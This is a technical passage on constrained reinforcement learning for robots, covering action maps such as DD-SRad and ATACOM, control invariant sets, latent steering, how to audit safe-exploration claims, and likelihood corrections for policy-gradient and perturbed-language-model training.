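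A rate limit protects against the kind of rapid jitter that nearly destroyed the tendon-driven robot neck. It requires $|a^i_t - a^i_{t-1}| \le \delta^i$ for each joint $i$, so the feasible set at each step is a box centred on the previous command.

Liao, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Constraint-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning Based on Dynamic Decoupled Spherical Radial Squashing*, introduce a map for this case called DD-SRad. It handles each joint separately:

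$$a^i_t = a^i_{t-1} + R^i\,\frac{u^i}{\sqrt{1+(u^i)^2}}.$$

The fraction lies strictly between −1 and 1. $R^i$ is the smaller of the rate limit $\delta^i$ and the distance to the joint's position limit in the direction of movement. If the motor's last command was 0.95, its upper limit is 1.0 and its rate limit is 0.2, the command can rise by at most 0.05 but fall by up to 0.2. A raw value of 1 then gives a command of 0.985, and a raw value of −1 gives 0.809. No raw value can break either limit, but random values centred on zero would tend to move the command away from the upper limit.

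The map can come arbitrarily close to every allowed action, and it needs no solver. The policy must observe the previous command, since the feasible set depends on it. When raw values are very large, changing them barely changes the command, which weakens the gradient, so Liao and colleagues add a penalty to keep raw values small.

An earlier method, SRad, used a ball instead of a box, with a radius equal to the strictest joint's limit. The ball excludes most of the feasible set when the joints' limits differ. In one test, a simulated ant had four joints with a limit of 0.2 and four with a limit of 0.5. Liao and colleagues' formula gives the box about 2,500 times the volume of the ball in this case.

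DD-SRad had a higher mean return than all five methods it was compared with on each of four simulated robots, using both SAC and TD3. With TD3 on the ant, it scored 4,260, compared with 1,246 for the ball and 1,998 for a projection that the critic did not account for. Its lead over the next-best method was sometimes small relative to the variation between the five seeds, for example 4,290 against 4,205 on HalfCheetah with SAC.

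DD-SRad and the other methods that build the limit into the map had no violations, so the comparison between them concerns performance, not safety. The figures in the "CV" column of their results equal the standard deviation of the return divided by the mean, and do not refer to constraint violations.

### Keeping every step of a flow policy feasible

A flow policy creates its action in several steps, so a map into the feasible set can act at each step. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds such a map to large pretrained robot policies. The map works for convex feasible sets with flat faces, and these sets can change with the robot's observations.

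1. Draw the starting noise from inside the feasible set.
2. Let the network propose the next step, $d$.
3. Calculate the fraction $\alpha$ of this step that would reach the nearest boundary.
4. If $\alpha$ is below 1, take only that fraction of the step. Otherwise take the whole step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the action is complete.

In the diamond example, suppose the unfinished action is (0.5, 0.2) and the network proposes adding (0.4, 0.1). The full step would raise the sum of the two commands by 0.5, but the sum can rise by only 0.3, so the step is scaled by $\alpha = 0.6$ and the result is (0.74, 0.26). Projecting the full step would have given (0.8, 0.2). Since the process starts inside the set and no step leaves it, the finished action is also in the set.

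The same map is active during training, so the network learns to work with it. Once a step reaches the boundary, making it longer has no effect, so this method loses gradient information too. It loses only the information about the step's length, and the network can still use the information about direction to aim along the boundary. If an unfinished action is already on the boundary and the next step points outwards, the action cannot move at all.

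Ma and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained policies, pi-0.5 and Fast-WAM, on four manipulation tasks. The constrained policies stayed within the position and velocity limits at every step. The table gives average success rates. "Cutting off" refers to a simple correction of forbidden actions, not to the truncated distributions described above.

| Method | Pi-0.5 | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.3% | 83.3% |
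| Projection | 76.3% | 75.5% |
| Cutting off | 76.8% | 81.8% |
| ActSafeGuard | 81.5% | 83.0% |

ActSafeGuard therefore preserved the success rate of one policy and raised that of the other. Both policies learned from demonstrations, not by trial and error. If a frozen decoder contained this map, though, every latent inside the feasible set would decode to an allowed action, however unusual the latent was, which latent exploration does not otherwise ensure. A latent policy would need its own map to keep its choices inside that set. Ma and colleagues did not test this combination.

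### Building a flow by hand

A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible maps, and a developer can design each map to enforce one constraint. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024) construct maps that squeeze all possible actions into a box, a ball or an ellipsoid. One of their examples is an agent that must avoid obstacles and keep its battery above 20%. When the battery is nearly empty, the map for the battery constraint allows only movements towards a charging station.

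Constraints whose maps come later in the chain take priority, because each map can change the output of the one before it. Rietz and colleagues present this as an advantage when two constraints conflict. But the chain guarantees only the last constraint, even when both could be satisfied. Suppose the first map puts a command between 0.5 and 1. The second constraint allows −1 to 0.6, and its map is $-0.2 + 0.8\tanh(x)$. The second map moves the command to between 0.17 and 0.41, which breaks the first constraint, although any command between 0.5 and 0.6 would satisfy both. If both constraints are hard, the developer needs a single map into the region where they overlap.

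### Learned maps sometimes miss

Some feasible sets are too irregular for a simple formula to map actions into them. For these sets, *FlowPG* (Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar, 2024) collects examples of allowed actions, a million for some tasks, and trains a normalizing flow to turn simple random latents into similar actions. It then freezes the flow and trains a policy to choose the latents, much as DSRL does with a diffusion policy.

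With normally distributed latents, this arrangement produced many violations because the policy could choose latents far from zero, which often decoded to forbidden actions. Brahmanage and colleagues switched to latents distributed almost evenly between −1 and 1 and confined the policy to that range.

They then tested the flow on 100,000 random latents per task. It decoded 99.98% of them to allowed actions for a two-jointed arm, 97.25% for HalfCheetah, 87.89% for Hopper, 86.58% for Walker2D and 85.56% for distributing bicycles among stations. If failures are independent, 94% of 100-step rollouts contain at least one disallowed action at a rate of 97.25%, and about 2% do at 99.98%. The flow also couldn't produce some allowed actions. For HalfCheetah, it could produce only 78% of them, and the best action might be among the rest.

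For this reason FlowPG projects any forbidden output before executing it. The projection provides the guarantee, and the flow makes it necessary less often.

The flow's accuracy on random latents is also a poor guide to its accuracy during training, because a learning policy favours particular latents. In a follow-up paper, Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, FlowPG proposed a forbidden action in 61% of training steps on the HalfCheetah task.

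The follow-up also introduces CV-Flows, which learns without examples of allowed actions. It trains the flow $f$ to minimise the average of

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CV}(f(w,s),s) - \log\left|\det J_f(w;s)\right|,$$

where $w$ is the latent, CV measures how far the resulting action violates the constraints, $\lambda$ is 1,000, and $J_f$ is the derivative of the flow with respect to the latent. The first term penalizes forbidden actions. The second rewards the flow for spreading its outputs out, since it could otherwise turn every latent into the same allowed action. The table shows the percentage of training steps in which each method proposed a forbidden action, before projection corrected it.

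| Task | SAC with projection | FlowPG | CV-Flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm, circular limit | 16.47 | 0.03 | 1.70 |
| Two-jointed arm, non-convex limit | 97.03 | 24.79 | 0.01 |
| Hopper, non-convex limit | 77.72 | 32.29 | 2.18 |
| HalfCheetah | 46.66 | 61.10 | 5.04 |

CV-Flows did much better than FlowPG on three of these tasks and worse on the first. It is most attractive for non-convex sets, where projection is slow and CV-Flows trained about ten times as fast as the methods that use projection. But every learned map violated the constraints some of the time on every robot task, so none can enforce a hard constraint without a final exact check.

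That check is exact only if the feasible set is specified exactly. Brahmanage and colleagues also trained a simulated spaceship to fly through a corridor without touching the walls. They had no formula for the allowed thrusts, so they estimated the set from flights with random actions. Even after projection onto this estimate, about 12% of episodes with CV-Flows ended in a violation, compared with 24% for SAC with projection.

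## Constraints on the states reached later

A map into the feasible set enforces the constraints only if the set is correct. The set is hard to work out when the constraints limit which states a system may reach, because an action that breaks no rule now can make a collision unavoidable a second later.

### Braking for a wall

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at $v = 10$ m/s and can speed up or brake at up to $b = 5$ m/s². With full braking, it stops in $v^2/2b = 100/10 = 10$ metres. When it is 9 metres from the wall, it has not touched anything, but it will hit the wall at 3.2 m/s even with full braking.

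The range of allowed actions therefore has to shrink while the vehicle is still far from the wall. Suppose the policy chooses a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds. It may choose only accelerations after which the vehicle could still stop in time, so the distance $d'$ and speed $v'$ at the end of the step must satisfy $d' \ge v'^2/2b$. The table applies this rule at a speed of 10 m/s.

| Distance to the wall | Feasible accelerations (m/s²) |
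|---|---|
| 13 m | −5 to 5 |
| 12 m | −5 to 4.8 |
| 11 m | −5 to 0 |
| 10.5 m | −5 to −2.5 |
| 10 m | Only −5 |
| 9 m | None |

A program that checked only whether the next step ends in a collision would allow full acceleration until the wall was about 1 metre away.

### Control invariant sets

The states from which the vehicle can still stop form a control invariant set. A set of states $\mathcal{C}$ is control invariant if every state in it has at least one action that keeps the system in the set. If no state in $\mathcal{C}$ breaks the constraint, a system that starts there can stay safe indefinitely. The set of all collision-free states is not control invariant, because it includes the vehicle at 10 m/s and 9 metres, where it can no longer stop in time.

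Such a set gives a feasible set for each state:

$$\mathcal{F}(s) = \{a \in \mathcal{A} : f(s,a) \in \mathcal{C}\},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains the actions the actuators can produce and $f(s,a)$ is the next state. Inside $\mathcal{C}$ this set is never empty. Whichever action the policy picks from it, the next state is again in $\mathcal{C}$ and again has a feasible action. The policy can therefore explore at random, with projection or a mask to keep it inside $\mathcal{F}(s)$. Developers can calculate feasible sets from a system's dynamics in this way, as for the drones in the previous section.

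For the vehicle, $\mathcal{C}$ is a one-line formula. For a robot with many joints, the standard methods compute it on a grid of states, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids the grid by using a backup policy. A state belongs to the paper's set if a simulation of the backup policy from that state reaches, within a fixed time, a small region known to be safe and breaks no limit on the way. For the vehicle, the backup policy would be full braking, and the region would be the states in which the vehicle is stopped in front of the wall. A projection then replaces each of the main policy's actions with the nearest action that keeps the backup available.

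A poor backup policy reduces performance but not safety, because it only makes the set smaller. Yun and colleagues therefore train the backup policy by reinforcement learning. In one simulated task, a vehicle had to stay within 1.8 metres of the middle of a lane while following a path that went as far as 2.5 metres from it. With the learned backup, the region from which the vehicle could recover was about 40% larger than with a hand-designed one, and the sideways tracking error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. Both versions were safe in all 10,000 test episodes. The proof assumes the dynamics are deterministic and known.

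Another approach builds the invariance into the actions. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), a DQN agent chooses among a fixed library of controllers for a hovering drone. The controllers share a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that none of them can raise above a certain level. As long as the drone behaves like the model, the agent can switch between them in any order, even at random, without leaving the safe set. However, it can explore only what the library contains. When the dynamics are unknown, the safe set has to be computed from data, as in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), and the guarantee is only probabilistic.

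### ATACOM: moving along the constraint surface

ATACOM, short for "Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold", needs neither a backup policy nor an optimization at every step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of the method.

1. Write each limit as $k(s) \le 0$. For a gripper that must stay on one side of a wall, $k$ is minus the distance to the wall.
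2. Add a slack variable $\mu \ge 0$ that measures the room left, so that $k(s) + \mu = 0$. The pairs $(s,\mu)$ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. While the system stays on it, every limit holds.
3. Let the slack change at the rate $\dot\mu = \alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$, where $\alpha(0) = 0$. The slack then shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and never gets there.
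4. Find the directions tangent to the surface, along which $k(s)+\mu$ stays at zero. The policy's output $u$ sets how far to move in each of them.

The command sent to the robot, $u_s$, comes from

$$\begin{bmatrix} u_s \\ u_\mu \end{bmatrix} = -J_u^{\dagger}\psi \;-\; \lambda J_u^{\dagger} c \;+\; B_u u.$$

The columns of $B_u$ are the tangent directions. $J_u$ describes how commands and slack change the constraints, and $J_u^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse. The term with $\psi$ cancels any drift that would occur without a command, such as that caused by an approaching obstacle. If the system has left the surface, the term with $c = k(s)+\mu$ pulls it back with strength $\lambda$.

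For a gripper whose velocity the policy sets directly, with a single wall, the formula multiplies the velocity perpendicular to the wall by $\alpha/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. If $\alpha(\mu) = e^{3\mu}-1$, where $\mu$ is the distance to the wall in metres, the gripper moves towards the wall at 99.9% of the requested speed from 1 metre away, 33% from 10 cm and 3% from 1 cm. Motion parallel to the wall stays at full speed. The policy can therefore sample any velocity, because the map slows the gripper as it approaches the wall.

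### What ATACOM requires

The developer needs a differentiable formula for every limit and a model of the robot in the form $\dot s = f(s) + G(s)u_s$. The number of limits active at once cannot exceed the number of independent commands the robot has. The robot must also be physically able to carry out the command that the formula returns, so the braking problem arises again.

If the policy sets accelerations instead of velocities, a limit on position alone doesn't work, because a command has no immediate effect on position. Liu and colleagues therefore replace $k(s) \le 0$ with a limit that includes the speed of approach. For the vehicle, the simplest such limit is $v \le \zeta d$, where $\zeta$ is a constant. Following this limit exactly means braking at $\zeta v$. With $\zeta = 1$, the vehicle may travel at 10 m/s when it is 10 metres away, but it would then have to brake at 10 m/s², twice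 its maximum. With $\zeta = 0.5$, the brakes are strong enough, but the vehicle must stay 20 metres away at that speed, although 10 would be enough. ATACOM does not find a good $\zeta$, and Liu and colleagues call constructing constraints that respect actuator limits an open problem. They add that the method considers only one step at a time, so a robot can still get trapped between several moving obstacles.

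With moving obstacles, the drift term depends on how fast they move. Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated episodes per setting with a hand-written policy. With ten obstacles circling at up to half the robot's top speed, the robot reached its target without a collision in every episode when it knew their exact velocities. This fell to 93% of episodes when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and to 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary. When the obstacles could move 1.5 times as fast as the robot, it succeeded in only 87% of episodes even with exact velocities, because some collisions were unavoidable. In an earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022), Liu, Zhang and colleagues used ATACOM on a real robot that brought a person a cup of water, with a neural network to estimate the distance to the person's body. The paper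 claims only that the method respects the constraints locally.

With model errors and disturbances, the guarantee is only that any violation stays bounded. If a disturbance moves the state at a rate of at most $\omega$, and the limit's value changes by at most $\eta_J$ per unit of movement, the violation settles at no more than about $\eta_J\omega/\lambda$. For a gripper that drifts at up to 5 cm/s with $\lambda = 10$ per second, this is 5 mm. A developer can compensate by moving the limit inwards by that amount, provided the bound on the disturbance is right and the controller runs fast enough for the continuous-time formula to apply.

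### Air hockey

Liu and colleagues tested ATACOM on a seven-joint industrial arm that learned to shoot a puck into a goal. The 21 limits on the arm covered its joint ranges, the edges and surface of the table, and the height of its wrist and elbow.

One simulation experiment gave ATACOM deliberately wrong values for the robot's top speed, from 50% to 150% of the true value. With the correct value, 0.1% of training episodes contained a violation, mainly because commands were sent only 50 times a second and the robot did not follow them exactly. Overestimates generally led to more violations than underestimates, because the map produced speeds that the robot could not reach. The controller capped these at the true limit, so the command that moved the arm was no longer the safe one. Underestimates made the shots slower.

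A policy that scored with 87% of its shots in simulation scored with only 12% on the real robot. After 3,000 more episodes on the robot, which took about 24 hours, it scored with 71%, compared with 30% for a conventional planner. The largest constraint violation was close to zero, but this was measured only in test sessions of 100 episodes, held after every 500 training episodes, so violations during training weren't counted. The arm evidently survived a day of trial and error, which is still rare evidence for exploration on hardware that could hit a table.

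The same map can protect a pretrained policy. In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) applied it to the actions of Octo, a generalist robot policy, and fine-tuned Octo on 500 demonstrations of air hockey that respected the limits. They recorded the largest violation in 500 simulated episodes at each of several points during fine-tuning. Octo kept breaking the limits without ATACOM but stayed within them when ATACOM was added, with a similar success rate. In tests with pi-0 on a real arm, the policy chose actions 15 times a second and ATACOM corrected them 60 times a second, because a limit that depends on the robot's position needs checking more often than a large model can act.

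### Directional constraints

In the wall example, ATACOM slows the gripper to 3% of its commanded speed at a distance of 1 cm, even when the command is to move away. A robot near a limit therefore has trouble leaving, which slows learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with ATACOM-DC. After cancelling the drift, the algorithm calculates whether the sampled action would bring the robot closer to each limit. It ignores the limits from which the robot is moving away and applies ATACOM to the rest. At 1 cm from the wall, a command to approach at 1 m/s still becomes 3 cm/s, but a command to retreat at 1 m/s goes through unchanged.

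They compared the two versions in simulation, with 15 random seeds each, on the seven-jointed air hockey arm, a flat three-jointed version of the same task, and a drone that follows a target around an obstacle. ATACOM-DC consistently learned faster and generally performed better by the end. Both versions kept violations close to zero. ATACOM-DC had slightly more in the first rounds of training, when it moves more freely, and usually the same or fewer later. Its faster air hockey shots also caused some small violations because the model left out the motors' torques and the low-level controller. In a variant that learns the limits from data, the change brought no clear benefit on the flat air hockey task with acceleration control.

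Magliano and colleagues argue that ATACOM-DC keeps the original guarantee if the model and the limits are perfect. The guarantee also requires that the corrected action still leads away from the limits the algorithm ignored, which can fail in a sharp corner. Suppose two walls meet at 60° and a command points into one of them and very slightly away from the other. The algorithm ignores the second wall and removes the motion into the first. The remaining motion runs along the first wall towards the second. A developer whose limits form sharp corners should recheck the ignored limits after the correction.

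### Checking predicted states in latent exploration

Two methods from late 2026 add a prediction of the robot's path, which limits on latents lack. Both steer a frozen generator while the robot is in use, without training a policy, though a latent policy could propose the starting point for either.

Chen and colleagues' noise-space trajectory optimization, INSPO, works with policies that turn a latent into a sequence of actions in a single pass. The algorithm starts with 8 to 32 latents, decodes each one, and uses a model of the dynamics to predict the resulting states. It adjusts the latents by gradient descent to reduce a penalty for predicted violations, plus a smaller penalty for latents of unusual length. The robot executes only the first part of a sequence before planning again. Among the latents whose sequences have no predicted violations in that first part, the algorithm picks the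 one that has moved least from its starting value. It also keeps half of the latents for the next round.

The penalty covers the whole sequence, but the strict check covers only the part about to be executed. In the braking example, a plan could pass that check and leave the vehicle 9 metres from the wall at 10 m/s. The method doesn't guarantee that a safe continuation exists, and Chen and colleagues say it needs a separate fail-safe for cases where the policy can't produce a safe continuation.

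In the block-pushing task where projection led to collisions in 24% to 28% of episodes, INSPO with 16 or 32 latents had none in 50 episodes, though the true rate could still be as high as 6%. On the benchmark for generalist policies, 2% to 6% of episodes contained a violation. A physical arm lifting a block past an obstacle collided in 2 of 10 trials, compared with 8 of 10 without steering ($p \approx 0.02$). As with projection, errors in following the planned path can cause a collision even when that path avoids all obstacles.

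Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, separate the choice of route from the repair of the path. Suppose a new obstacle blocks the left-hand route around a post. A filter that shifts individual points of the path can push them out of the obstacle, but the path stays on the left and may never reach the goal. Their generator has a latent $z$ with at most four coordinates, and training arranges it so that nearby latents give similar routes. The method first moves $z$ to increase the safety margin at the worst point of the decoded path. For a path with points $\tau^0(z), \dots, \tau^H(z)$ it uses a smooth version of this minimum,

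$$m_\beta(z) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{k=0}^{H} e^{-\beta\,(b(\tau^k(z)) - \delta)},$$

where $b$ is positive outside the obstacle, $\delta$ is an extra buffer, and a larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the true minimum. It then corrects the points of the path with a control barrier function. This is a condition on how fast $b$ may fall near the boundary, or must rise beyond it, and a small optimization finds the least change to the path that satisfies it.

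Only path correction enforces the constraint. Without it, 10% to 20% of the paths were safe, and the worst point was usually still inside the buffer when the latent had finished moving. With correction alone and no latent steering, 98% to 100% of the paths were safe, but at most 53% reached the goal. With both, every path was safe in all nine combinations of task and obstacle, and 82% to 100% reached the goal. Sampling up to 64 latents and keeping the one with the largest margin did not replace steering, as at most 48% of those paths reached the goal.

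These are percentages of planned paths. The guarantee covers the points of the plan, and for the robot arm it covers only the gripper's path. If the arm's elbow hit the obstacle or the gripper deviated from the plan, that would not count as a violation.

### Auditing a claim of safe exploration

An audit should count violations by any part of the robot's body, in the states the robot actually reached, from the first step of training. Some methods begin with a warm-up phase in which the robot moves without constraints. In Magliano and colleagues' tests with learned limits, much of the improvement in safety came from shortening that phase. A count that began after the warm-up, or covered only the finished policy, would have missed that improvement.

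Averages can hide the worst violations. In the lane-keeping task, Yun and colleagues tested a version of SAC that penalizes violations with an adjustable multiplier, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost. The SAC version was safe in 30% of test episodes and CPO in 64%. But the SAC version never left the lane by more than about 1 metre, whereas CPO's worst excursion was 77 metres. CPO's safety also varied greatly between random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval for a typical seed from 33% to nearly 100%. Published results should therefore include the largest violation and the worst seed as well as the mean.

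The safety layer also needs to be tested when its model is wrong. If the vehicle's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, a layer that starts full braking only 10 metres from the wall lets the vehicle hit it at 4.5 m/s. A simulator that uses the same dynamics as the safety layer would never reveal this, and running it mainly shows that the code matches the proof. The most useful errors to introduce make the layer overestimate the safety margin, such as weaker brakes, delayed measurements, or obstacles that move faster than their estimated speed.

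Switching the layer off in simulation is also a useful test. When Yun and colleagues did this with their trained drone policy, the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 0%. The policy had learned to rely on the projection, so the drone would be unsafe if that code failed or someone left it out. Adding the layer only after training kept every episode safe but made tracking 41% to 45% worse. The log should also record each time the layer finds no feasible action, because the guarantee does not apply then, even if the robot happens to miss the obstacle.

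## Computing the likelihoods that the update needs

A map into the feasible set guarantees that actions satisfy the constraints, however badly the policy learns. But if the algorithm computes an action's likelihood from the wrong distribution, training can stall or drift, leaving a robot that satisfies the constraints but can't do its task. How hard it is to compute the correct likelihood depends on where the randomness enters and on the learning algorithm.

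### Which updates need a likelihood

The basic policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)\right],$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The algorithm needs only the gradient of the log-likelihood, known as the score, so any factor in the likelihood that doesn't depend on $\theta$ drops out. PPO and GRPO divide a new likelihood by an old one, and such a factor cancels there too. For a normal policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the score for the mean is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which averages zero over the policy's own actions.

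Soft Actor-Critic maximises reward plus $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, $\mathcal{H} = -\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)]$, so it needs the value of the log-likelihood as well as its gradient. It also differentiates through the sampled action, which requires writing the action as a smooth function of $\theta$ and of noise whose distribution doesn't depend on $\theta$.

Deterministic actor-critic methods such as TD3 and its predecessor DDPG follow the critic's gradient instead, so they never compute a likelihood and can collect data with any kind of noise. Evolution strategies don't need action likelihoods either, because they are policy-gradient methods that treat the whole weight vector as a single action. The score of the perturbed weights $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon$ is $\varepsilon/\sigma$, which the algorithm can compute directly from the noise $\varepsilon$ it sampled.

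| Update | Likelihood of each action | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | Gradient of its logarithm | Optional bonus |
| PPO, GRPO | Ratio of new to old | Optional bonus |
| Soft Actor-Critic | Value and gradient, for fresh samples | Required |
| DQN, DDPG, TD3 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Evolution strategies | Not needed | Not needed |

### Parameter noise: one draw or the average over draws

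Once the algorithm has drawn a perturbation $\varepsilon$, the policy is an ordinary network with weights $\theta+\varepsilon$, and its likelihoods are as easy to compute as the clean policy's. The hard quantity is the likelihood of a rollout's actions averaged over every perturbation the algorithm might have drawn:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\left[\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\, \theta+\varepsilon)\right].$$

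For a neural network, this integral has no formula, and it doesn't split into a product of one factor per step. Suppose the motor's mean command is 0.8 plus an offset with standard deviation 0.1, held for the whole rollout, and each command also receives fresh noise with standard deviation 0.05. Averaged over offsets, a command of 0.9 has a density of 2.39 at any one step. If the steps were independent, two such commands in a row would have a joint density of $2.39^2 \approx 5.7$. The true value is 13.6, because a first command of 0.9 suggests a positive offset, which makes a second command of 0.9 more likely.

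Plappert and colleagues avoid the integral by differentiating after the draw. The distribution of $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the clean weights, so the gradient can move inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a^i_t \mid s^i_t;\, \theta + \sigma\varepsilon^i)\,(R^i_t - b^i_t).$$

Here $\varepsilon^i$ is standard normal noise, $R^i_t$ is the reward that rollout $i$ collects from step $t$ onwards, and $b^i_t$ is a baseline that reduces the variance. The algorithm evaluates each rollout at the weights that produced it and applies the resulting gradient to the clean weights. The perturbed policy must still sample its actions at random, since a deterministic policy has no density to differentiate. In principle the same formula gives a gradient for the size of the noise, but Plappert and colleagues set the size with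 their adaptive rule.

Computing the actions' likelihoods at the clean weights would be a mistake. If a rollout's offset is +0.1 and the policy's own standard deviation is 0.1, the clean policy's score averages $0.1/0.01 = 10$ over that rollout instead of zero. Any error in the baseline then pushes the mean systematically towards or away from the offset.

State-dependent exploration is easier because the action is linear in the noise. In the version by Raffin and colleagues, each action component has the normal density given earlier, with mean $\mu_j$ and, for features $z_i$, standard deviation $\hat\sigma_j = \sqrt{\sum_i (\sigma_{ij} z_i)^2}$. PPO and SAC can use this density in place of their usual one. Its derivative also lets them learn the noise scale:

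$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial \sigma_{ij}} = \frac{(a_j-\mu_j)^2 - \hat\sigma_j^2}{\hat\sigma_j^3}\cdot\frac{z_i^2\,\sigma_{ij}}{\hat\sigma_j}.$$

With features of 1 and 2 and a noise scale of 0.1 on each, $\hat\sigma_j$ is 0.22. For an action 0.3 from the mean, the derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to the two noise scales are 1.6 and 6.4. If that action turns out well, the algorithm increases both noise scales, and it increases the one on the larger feature four times as much.

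This density is correct for a single step. Between redraws, however, successive actions share the same noise, so multiplying their separate densities repeats the error of using 5.7 in place of 13.6. Redrawing the noise at every step removes the error but also the smoothness. Raffin and colleagues note that if the noise enters the network non-linearly, even the single-step distribution is usually unknown.

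### Corrections for language models

PSN-GRPO draws its answers from a perturbed model $\tilde\theta$ but trains the clean model $\theta$. Bai and colleagues therefore multiply each token's contribution to the GRPO objective by

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t)}{\pi_{\tilde\theta}(a_t)},\; 10\right).$$

If the clean model gives a token a probability of 20% and the perturbed model gives it 5%, the weight is the ratio of the two, 4. If the perturbed model gives it only 1%, the ratio is 20 and the cap reduces it to 10, which stops a few rare tokens from dominating the update. If the clean model gives it 1% and the perturbed model 20%, the weight is 0.05. The tokens that the noise made much more likely therefore count least. An unbiased estimate for the clean model requires this, but it also means that the model learns less from any discovery that depended on those tokens.

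With a fixed noise scale, the correction raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 74.3% to 76.9%. Plain GRPO solved 74.7%, so parameter noise without the correction brought no gain on this measure. Adding the correction to plain GRPO made almost no difference, as expected when the same model generates the samples and learns from them.

Correcting each token separately is still incomplete, because the perturbed model also wrote the text before that token. The exact weight for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios. If the clean model's probabilities are 0.5% lower on average, the token weights in a 2,000-token answer are each close to 1, but their product is about 0.00004. Exact weights would leave almost no data to learn from, so Bai and colleagues accept some bias to keep the variance manageable.

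In the 3PO methods B3PO and M3PO, Venkatkrishna and colleagues avoid the mismatch by computing the gradient at the same perturbed weights that generated the answers, much as in Plappert and colleagues' formula. They take one gradient step per batch, so the ratio is 1 and needs no correction.

C3PO has no such single set of weights, since four models contribute to each group. The algorithm draws a fifth perturbed model, $\theta'$, for the update and compares it with model $n$, which wrote answer $o$:

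$$\rho = \frac{\pi_{\theta'}(o \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_n}(o \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the question. It discards the answer if $\rho$ is below 0.5 or above 2, and otherwise applies GRPO's usual ratio with model $n$ as the old policy. Storing each model's noise and replaying it for the update would be an alternative, but it would take more memory.

The limits on $\rho$ are strict for long answers. In a 2,000-token answer, the two models' probabilities can differ by only about 0.035% per token on average, although larger differences on individual tokens can cancel out. Longer answers are more likely to be discarded, and so are answers from noisier models. This may be one reason C3PO collapsed when the noise was about three times larger. Developers who use C3PO should log the share of answers it discards, broken down by length.

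### Latents and the density of a decoded action

A latent policy usually draws its latent $w$ from a normal distribution, so $\pi_\theta(w \mid s)$ is simple. The decoded action $a = D(s,w)$ is harder. If the decoder is one-to-one, the change-of-variables formula gives

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid s)}{\left|\det \partial D/\partial w\right|},$$

where the determinant measures how much the decoder stretches the space around $w$. If many latents decode to the same action, one has to add up the contributions of all of them.

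Training on latents makes this calculation unnecessary. The probability of a rollout is the product of the policy's probabilities for the latents and the environment's probabilities for the next states. A frozen decoder counts as part of the environment, so only the latents' probabilities depend on $\theta$. PPO can therefore use $\pi_\theta(w \mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(w \mid s)$, which is the exact ratio for the problem of choosing latents.

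Noise aliasing does make the ratio noisier. The robot from an earlier section passes a post on the left for negative latents and on the right for positive ones. If the latent's standard deviation is 1 and its mean moves from 0 to 0.5, the probability of going right rises from 50% to 69%, a ratio of 1.38. But the latent ratio is 0.98 at $w = 0.2$ and 1.87 at $w = 1.5$, although both latents send the robot to the right. These ratios average 1.38 over all the latents that lead right, so the estimate is correct on average, but PPO needs more samples to average out the differences.

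Entropy also has a different meaning when it is computed over latents. Two latent distributions with means of 0 and 3 have the same entropy if their standard deviations are equal, but the first makes the robot choose each side half the time, while the second makes it go right in 99.9% of trials. SAC's entropy bonus therefore rewards varied latents without ensuring varied behaviour, which may help to explain how DSRL could settle on one of four equally good goals.

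Computing the action's own density is expensive for a flow policy. If the policy takes $K$ steps of size $h$ along its predicted direction $v$, starting from standard normal noise $w$, then

$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \log \mathcal{N}(w;0,I) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left|\det\left(I + h\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial x_k}\right)\right|,$$

provided that each step is one-to-one. With pi-0's 1,600 coordinates, building one of these matrices takes 1,600 backward passes through the network that generates actions. Ten steps would take 16,000 passes for the likelihood of one action, and training would have to differentiate the result again. Random estimates of the determinants are much cheaper. But PPO exponentiates the log-likelihoods to form its ratio, so an error of 1 in the difference changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7.

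When a diffusion policy adds fresh noise at every step, many chains of intermediate vectors can end in the same action, so computing the action's density requires integrating over all of them. But each step is a normal draw, so the density of a single chain is a product of normal densities. An algorithm can treat every denoising step as an action and use that product in the ratio. It then has to store the intermediate vectors, and a policy with ten denoising steps turns a 100-step rollout into 1,000 decisions. Steering a frozen decoder avoids these problems unless the developer decides to train the decoder too.

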